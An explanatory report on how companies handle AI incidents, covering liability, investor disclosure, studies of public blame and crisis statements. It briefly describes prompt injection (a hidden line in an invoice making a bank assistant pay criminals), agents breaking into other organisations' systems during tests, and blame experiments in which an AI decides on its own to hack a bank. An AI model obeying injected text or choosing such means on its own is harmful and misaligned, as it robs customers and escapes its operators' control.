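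Weak cybersecurity can also make a product defective. If an attacker uses a vulnerability to injure someone, the attacker's guilt doesn't reduce what the maker owes the victim, although the maker can try to recover the money from the attacker. The maker also remains responsible for updates under its control, including security updates it should have supplied but didn't. A customer who ignored an update that would have prevented the damage may receive less compensation.

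The Directive would not help an Irish customer recover money lost in any of the three ways Ruth lost her £500. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data that people don't use for work. If the hostile invoice had made the assistant delete a customer's family photographs, for example, the customer might have a claim. The Directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, discrimination or breaches of privacy, so victims of these have to rely on other laws.

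It is less clear how courts will treat misuse. Someone who becomes ill after classmates spread a fake nude of her has suffered a kind of harm that the Directive covers. But she would have to show that the image generator was defective, even though it did what its user asked. She could argue that the public is entitled to expect a generator to refuse such requests. The Directive exempts developers who supply free and open-source software outside a commercial activity, so this argument would fail against the developers of some of the tools that are easiest to abuse.

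The Directive also gives companies a reason to keep good incident records. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and if the company doesn't, the court must presume that the product was defective. Courts can also presume a defect when one is likely but the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove. A provider that has saved the log and the exact version of the model is much better able to show that its product was not at fault.

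### What companies tell investors

Companies listed in the United States also have to tell investors about *material* risks, meaning those that a reasonable investor would probably consider important. Allmendinger and colleagues used this rule to test which AI harms companies disclose. For each of 1,901 incidents, they checked whether the company had disclosed that type of risk in its filings before the incident or in the next one after it. In half the cases, the company had done neither.

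Companies disclosed the type of risk involved more often than average for system failures, a group that includes attacks as well as errors. They never disclosed it in 33% of system failures (263 of 796), compared with 42% of cases involving fraud, scams and manipulation.

The researchers attribute this to who bears the cost. A company may face lawsuits, repairs and lost customers when its product breaks or an attacker gets into it, so the risk matters to its investors. But if a fraudster uses the product to rob a stranger, the stranger loses the money, and American law largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post, such as deepfake advertisements for scams. By the researchers' account, companies disclose fraud only once regulators or courts make the fraud expensive for them.

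This explanation is plausible, but the difference between 33% and 42% is weak evidence for it. Only 8% of the matched incidents involve malicious use, and some of those are disinformation, so the fraud figure must be based on fewer than 100 cases. A sample of that size has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so the difference could be due to chance. The evidence is much stronger for harms spread across society, such as disinformation and damage to the news media. In 98% of those cases, companies never disclosed the type of risk. Few people can sue over such harms, which fits the explanation.

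The figures also overstate how well companies disclosed risks, because a vague sentence was enough to count. Microsoft's warning that "AI algorithms may be flawed" counted as disclosure for an incident in which its Bing chatbot made things up. The researchers had two AI models check 94 of the matches, and both found that around half of the passages described the specific kind of system or use. Companies that list many risks will also match many incidents by chance. Companies had disclosed the relevant risk before the incident for 62% of system failures, but shuffling the risk types among each company's incidents would still have produced 54%.

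Disclosure has improved. The share of system failures that companies never disclosed fell from 61% in 2016–19 to 19% in 2024–26. But the study leaves out private companies such as OpenAI and depends on incidents that reached the press. It also can't show that any company broke the law, because a harm can be serious for its victims but too small to matter to investors in a company as large as Alphabet.

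A company that only deploys AI should take particular care to disclose risks in advance. Such companies had disclosed the relevant risk before 24% of their incidents, compared with 58% for companies that only provided the system. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that deployers may rely on general warnings about faulty products, which can leave out risks specific to AI.

After an incident, a company should also reread the risk warnings in its past investor filings. Warning that attackers "may" exploit a product can mislead investors if attackers have already done so. In 2019, Facebook paid $100 million to settle charges that it had presented the misuse of its users' data as hypothetical when it knew it had happened. The staff who write the filings therefore need to hear about serious incidents from all three teams.

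## How the public judges and blames each kind

Most members of the public hear of an AI incident through a headline and a short company statement, and decide from these who was at fault. No study seems to compare these judgements directly across accidental failures, misuse and hacks. There is fairly good evidence on misuse and on AI systems that choose harmful means themselves, less on ordinary mistakes, and hardly any on hacks by outsiders.

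### Blame for an AI that hacks a bank

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five experiments with people in Britain and the United States. Participants read an invented report that hundreds of accounts at "Zonda National Bank" had been hacked, with losses of millions of dollars. They rated each party from 0 to 100 on how far it had caused the harm, how much blame it deserved and how well it could have foreseen the outcome.

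In the second experiment, about 160 people each read one of three versions. In one, a user called Henry Brown orders the AI to make money quickly by breaking into accounts at the bank, which is misuse from the provider's point of view. In another, Brown asks it only to "generate money quickly", and the AI decides on its own to hack the bank. In the third, Brown just tells the AI about his political ambitions, and it starts to seek money and power by itself.

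In each version, participants put more blame on whoever had decided to break into the bank. When Brown ordered the hacking, mean blame was 86.7 for him and 47.4 for the AI. When he only asked for money, it was 49.7 for him and 73.7 for the AI. In the third version, the AI chose the goal as well as the means, which made no measurable difference to the ratings (49.4 and 73.2).

Participants disagreed widely about how much to blame the AI. When Brown ordered the hacking, the standard deviation of their ratings of the AI was about 33 points, compared with about 29 if they had picked numbers between 0 and 100 at random. The average was 47.4, but many people hardly blamed the AI and many blamed it heavily. The report called Brown "a malicious user" in this version but not in the others, which may have raised his blame rating.

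Another experiment swapped the roles, so that an AI told Brown to make money and he decided to hack the bank. Participants gave him a mean blame rating of about 94, compared with about 74 for an AI that made the same decision. People seem to blame an AI for such a decision, but less than they would blame a person.

### When the developer skipped precautions

The fourth experiment matters most for a company because it added the AI's developer to the report. In the version where Brown ordered the hacking, the developer had found in testing that the AI could suggest ways to attack banks, but released it anyway to beat competitors. In the version where he only asked for money, the developer had not done enough security testing, and experts said it could have anticipated the failure with proper tests. This table gives the mean blame ratings from both experiments.

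| What participants read | User | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| User orders the hacking; no mention of the developer | 86.7 | 47.4 | – |
| User asks only for money; no mention of the developer | 49.7 | 73.7 | – |
| User orders the hacking; developer ignored its test results | 87.5 | 49.2 | 77.8 |
| User asks only for money; developer skipped adequate tests | 36.4 | 68.5 | 82.2 |

Brown's order to commit a crime did little to protect the developer from blame. Participants blamed him slightly more than the developer, but they gave both high ratings. They rated each party on a separate scale, so blaming one more didn't require blaming another less. Brown's rating was about 51 points lower when the AI acted on its own than when he misused it. The developer's was about four points higher, a difference that could easily be chance.

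Participants didn't shift the blame from the developer to a careless user either. The last version also said that Brown had gone grocery shopping while the AI worked, and that the developer expected users to supervise it closely. Participants still rated Brown's blame at only 36.4, lower than when the report hadn't mentioned a developer, though the drop was only just statistically significant. Brown's blame also fell, to 28.2, in a fifth experiment that described the AI as two parts, a language model that plans and a tool that acts. People seem to blame a well-meaning user less when a report names more parties that contributed to the harm.

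"We didn't know" also seems to be a weak excuse. Participants rated the developer that had seen the danger in its tests 80.8 for foresight and the one that hadn't tested properly 61.7, but they blamed the second just as much.

Carro and Lagnado also asked how likely the losses would have been without each party's contribution. When Brown ordered the hacking and nobody mentioned the developer, participants rated the likelihood of the losses without him at about 24 out of 100. When they also read that the developer had knowingly released a dangerous system, they rated it at about 59. They may have expected somebody else to misuse the AI sooner or later. If so, a company that blames a user for abusing its product gives people reason to ask why the user was able to do it.

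These results don't show how much blame a company avoids by taking precautions, because every developer in the experiment had neglected them. A version with a developer that tested thoroughly and fixed the problems it found would have shown this. In theory, people should blame such a developer less. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) describes a psychological model in which people blame someone for unintended harm if that person had a duty to prevent it and was able to. A company that did everything it reasonably could has met its duty, even if the harm happened anyway.

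### Ordinary mistakes

The bank experiments all involve a crime, so they are weak evidence of how people would judge an assistant that mishears a name. Car crashes are a closer comparison. Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars* describes a study in which 5,000 people judged fatal accidents in cars where a human and a machine shared control. When the secondary driver wrongly took over and steered the car off course, respondents clearly blamed that driver, whether human or machine.

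The evidence is less clear when both the person and the machine make a mistake. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* cites one experiment in which people blamed the automated driver less in such cases, and another in which they blamed automated drivers more in every situation tested. So if the assistant mishears "Hale", the screen shows "Hall", and Ruth taps to confirm without reading it, her bank can't assume that the public will side with the bank.

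Some people would blame Ruth. In *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025), participants who read about badly behaved AI systems often criticised the user as well. They thought users should understand an AI's limits, and several wondered why the user hadn't switched it off or tried another model. Others blamed the programmer for making the system behave as it did.

The researcher Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a related problem, in which the person nearest to a machine gets too much of the blame when it fails. A bank puts Ruth in that position if it answers her complaint with "you confirmed the payment".

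People also distinguish between who is to blame and who should pay. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* cites a survey in which respondents held both developers and users responsible for harm caused by machines, but expected developers to pay more. Someone could therefore think that Ruth should have read the screen and still expect the bank to refund her.

### Hacks by outsiders

In August 2026, after news that AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests, YouGov asked the British public who bears the most responsibility in such cases. Of those surveyed, 56% chose the company that built and deployed the AI, 14% the individual researchers or engineers, 8% the government or regulators, and 7% the company whose systems the AI had entered. Another 14% didn't know.

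The 7% figure, though encouraging for companies that get hacked, may not apply to most hacks. In the cases behind the poll, the intruding software belonged to a known AI company, so respondents had an obvious culprit. When a thief is never identified, customers may blame the company that was supposed to keep him out. The poll also combined building and deploying an AI into one answer, so it can't show how people would divide the blame between Ruth's bank and its provider.

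Among respondents, 64% supported making companies legally liable for damage their AI causes and 61% supported stricter regulation of testing, but only 24% favoured self-regulation and voluntary codes.

RAND's *Hacked Autonomous Vehicles* examines who might be liable in civil law when a vehicle is hacked, for example when a lone hacker disables a car and demands a ransom from its owner. It doesn't examine whom the public would blame. The bank experiments don't answer that question either, because participants never rated the bank, even in the versions that mention that the AI found security flaws in its systems.

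Experiments on ordinary data breaches would be a useful guide to how people assign blame when someone steals stored recordings, but probably a less useful one for prompt injections. When a hidden line in an invoice makes Ruth's assistant pay a criminal, she sees her own assistant send the money. She might well blame a faulty product, even if the bank sees itself as the victim of a crime.

### Which failures people expect

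How surprised people are by an incident depends partly on what they already think AI can do wrong. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues surveyed 960 Americans in August 2025 for *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026). Each participant read one of 24 scenarios about an invented chatbot called Waso. Some saw only the task, such as finding a recipe for a friend with a nut allergy, and suggested what could go wrong. Others also read about a failure, such as a recipe that contained nuts, and judged how likely it was.

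Of the answers about what could go wrong, 26.7% mentioned hallucination, where the chatbot states something false as fact, and 27.8% mentioned other kinds of poor output. Hallucination also came up in 15.3% of participants' explanations of their general opinion of AI's abilities. Participants rarely mentioned malicious use in either set of answers.

When the researchers described a failure to them, participants tended to rate problems with how people use AI as more likely than other kinds, so the survey doesn't show that people think misuse is unlikely. Most scenarios also asked participants to imagine using Waso themselves, and few people imagine themselves as criminals. The two scenarios meant to show malicious use were about conspiracy theories and a false report of a train crash, not fraud. The researchers left out attacks that make a model misbehave because these overlapped with other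 categories, so the survey can't show whether people know about prompt injection.

The participants also knew more about AI than most Americans, as 85% had used ChatGPT, compared with 34% of adults in another survey. If even they rarely thought of misuse without being asked about it, a bank shouldn't assume its customers know that an assistant can copy a relative's voice. Many customers would learn more from a warning about voice fraud than from a notice that "AI can make mistakes", which mostly repeats what they know.

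When asked who should deal with the potential harms of AI, 48.9% of respondents named governments or regulators, 46.7% AI companies, 11.6% users and 7.1% the general public. They could name more than one, and 29.5% wanted a joint effort. Respondents mainly expected users to check what a chatbot told them and not rely on it too much. Some wanted governments to prevent malicious use. These answers are about who should prevent harm, not who is to blame for a particular loss, though people who expect a company to prevent harm have a reason to blame it when it doesn't try.

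### Whether it helps to blame the AI

After an accident, a company may be tempted to talk about its AI as if it were an employee who had made a bad decision. Stanford Medical Center did something similar in 2020, when only seven of its more than 1,300 resident physicians were on the list for the first doses of the COVID-19 vaccine. Its leaders apologised and blamed the oversight on a "very complex" algorithm. At least 100 residents protested, some chanting "Algorithm sucks".

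Joo's *It's the AI's fault, not mine* tests whether an AI can serve as a scapegoat. In the first of three studies, 180 people read about real incidents, such as photo software that labelled black people as gorillas, and divided responsibility among the AI, its programmer, the company and the government. People who saw more of a human-like mind in the AI assigned more responsibility to it and less to the company. Each extra point on a seven-point scale of perceived mind went with about four percentage points more for the AI and about three fewer for the company.

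The other two studies gave some participants an AI with a name and hobbies, such as Tony, who liked to play the guitar. Participants blamed these AIs more, but the company's share of the blame fell only in the study where shares had to add up to 100%, so that any extra blame for the AI had to reduce someone else's share. This drop was barely significant under a one-sided test and would not have been significant under the more common two-sided test. In all three studies, participants blamed the company more than the AI.

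*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether realistic human-like wording affects whom people hold responsible for harm. In the study, 718 Americans read several pages of articles about AI. Half received articles with human-like language, such as models that "think", and half received the same facts in mechanical terms. Before and after reading, participants ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI by their responsibility for various harms. The wording made little or no difference to the rankings.

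Another 97 people read articles about the catastrophic dangers of AI. They came away with a worse view of AI's effect on society and less faith in safety testing, but showed no sign of holding users or developers more or less responsible. Opinions about who is responsible may be fairly stable, at least over a single sitting. A bank is therefore unlikely to gain much by saying "the assistant decided to pay Mr Hall", and may make customers worry about the assistant's future decisions.

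### How crisis communication theory fits AI incidents

The communication researcher W. Timothy Coombs developed *situational crisis communication theory* to help companies choose how to respond to crises such as accidents and crimes. The theory sorts crises by how responsible people are likely to think the organisation is.

| Group | Typical events | Responsibility people assign | Suggested response |
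|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | Natural disaster, false rumour, product tampering by an outsider | Little | Tell people how to stay safe and what happened |
| Accidental | Equipment or a product fails for technical reasons | Some | Also explain that the harm was unintended or hard to control |
| Preventable | Human error, a risk the organisation knowingly took, a broken law | A lot | Apologise and compensate |

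Safety advice comes first in every group of crises. An organisation that has had similar crises before, or has treated people badly, should expect more blame and respond as if the crisis were in a more serious group.

The experiment with the developer suggests that it is a mistake to match these groups with the categories of AI incident. That matching would treat the company as a victim in a hack, a misheard name as an accident, and misuse as similar to tampering by an outsider. In the experiment, a malicious user ordered the crime, but participants gave the developer a blame rating of 77.8, much as the theory predicts for a preventable crisis. The theory fits this result only if the team classifies incidents by its own precautions as well as by who meant harm.

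So the same kind of incident can belong in any of the groups. If the invoice used to rob Ruth relies on a trick nobody has seen before, and the bank had limited payments to new accounts, the bank can fairly claim to be a victim. But if a researcher had reported the trick in March and nobody had acted on it, the theft was preventable.

The theory also has to be applied to each company separately. In the cases YouGov asked about, the company whose systems the AI entered looks like a victim to most people, while the AI company looks responsible for a preventable crisis. Ruth's bank and its provider could likewise fall into different groups after the same theft.

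The theory doesn't obviously account for an AI that people blame in its own right. This may not matter much for now, since participants in the bank experiment who blamed the AI heavily still blamed the developer more. It is less clear whether the recommended responses work. The blame experiments didn't ask whether participants would stop using the product, and none of them tested how a company's statement affected participants.

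### What to say after each kind of incident

In the first few hours, the company often doesn't know which kind of incident it has. It should say what has happened to customers and what they can do, without guessing at the cause. Ruth's bank could write, "Some customers' assistants have paid the wrong accounts. Please check your recent payments and call us if you don't recognise one. We don't know the cause yet." If the company guesses wrong, it will have to correct itself in public, as Anthropic did when it withdrew its first explanation of its agents' break-ins.

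**After an accidental failure**, the company should say what went wrong, take responsibility and tell people how it will put things right. For example, it could say, "Our assistant misheard some names and sent money to the wrong people. We have refunded everyone we know of, and we are checking other voice payments made since 3 March." It shouldn't add that customers ought to have read the confirmation screen. It can redesign the screen and explain the change later.

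Some evidence supports accepting fault directly. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of apologies by chatbots, cites earlier work in which robots that accepted responsibility for an error kept more of their users' trust than robots that blamed something else. But many participants in the chatbot study saw responsibility as spread across the code, the developers and the company. So someone at the bank should apologise, in addition to the automatic "I'm sorry" from Ruth's assistant.

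The kind of error also matters. One participant in that study thought inventing a whole article was different from mixing up a time zone. If the assistant told Ruth it had paid her rent when it had made no payment, the bank should explain how she can check its other messages, because she now has reason to doubt them all.

**After misuse**, the provider can say that a criminal used its product. This is true, and people do blame the criminal. But the provider should also say what it had done to prevent the misuse. If the voice feature only asked users to tick a box saying they had permission, a reasonable statement would be, "A fraudster used our product to copy a man's voice without his permission. We did not check that he had agreed. We have switched off voice copying until we can." This is uncomfortable to admit, but journalists could find out about the tick box anyway by opening an account.

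A statement that mentions only the user may also fail to satisfy regulators, as happened when X threatened Grok's users with consequences for illegal images. The people depicted need other information, such as how to get an image removed.

**After a hack**, customers first need to know what the attacker could reach and how to protect themselves. The company can then call the attacker a criminal without sounding helpless. Ruth's bank might write, "Criminals sent emails that made our assistant pay them. Turn off the mail reader until we tell you it is safe. We will refund the stolen payments."

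The statement should describe the whole product as the customer sees it. Meta defended its Instagram support tool by saying the bug was in separate code, but that means little to someone who has lost an account. A bank that blames its provider, or a provider that blames the bank's settings, has the same problem. The bank and the provider should agree on one version of the facts and argue in private about who pays.

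"We were hacked" is a reasonable defence for a company that can show what it did to prevent the attack. A company that ignored a warning should admit it in its first full statement, after taking legal advice on the wording. The developer in the bank experiment looked bad partly because an investigation revealed what its own tests had found. A company that leaves the warning out risks more bad press for hiding it.
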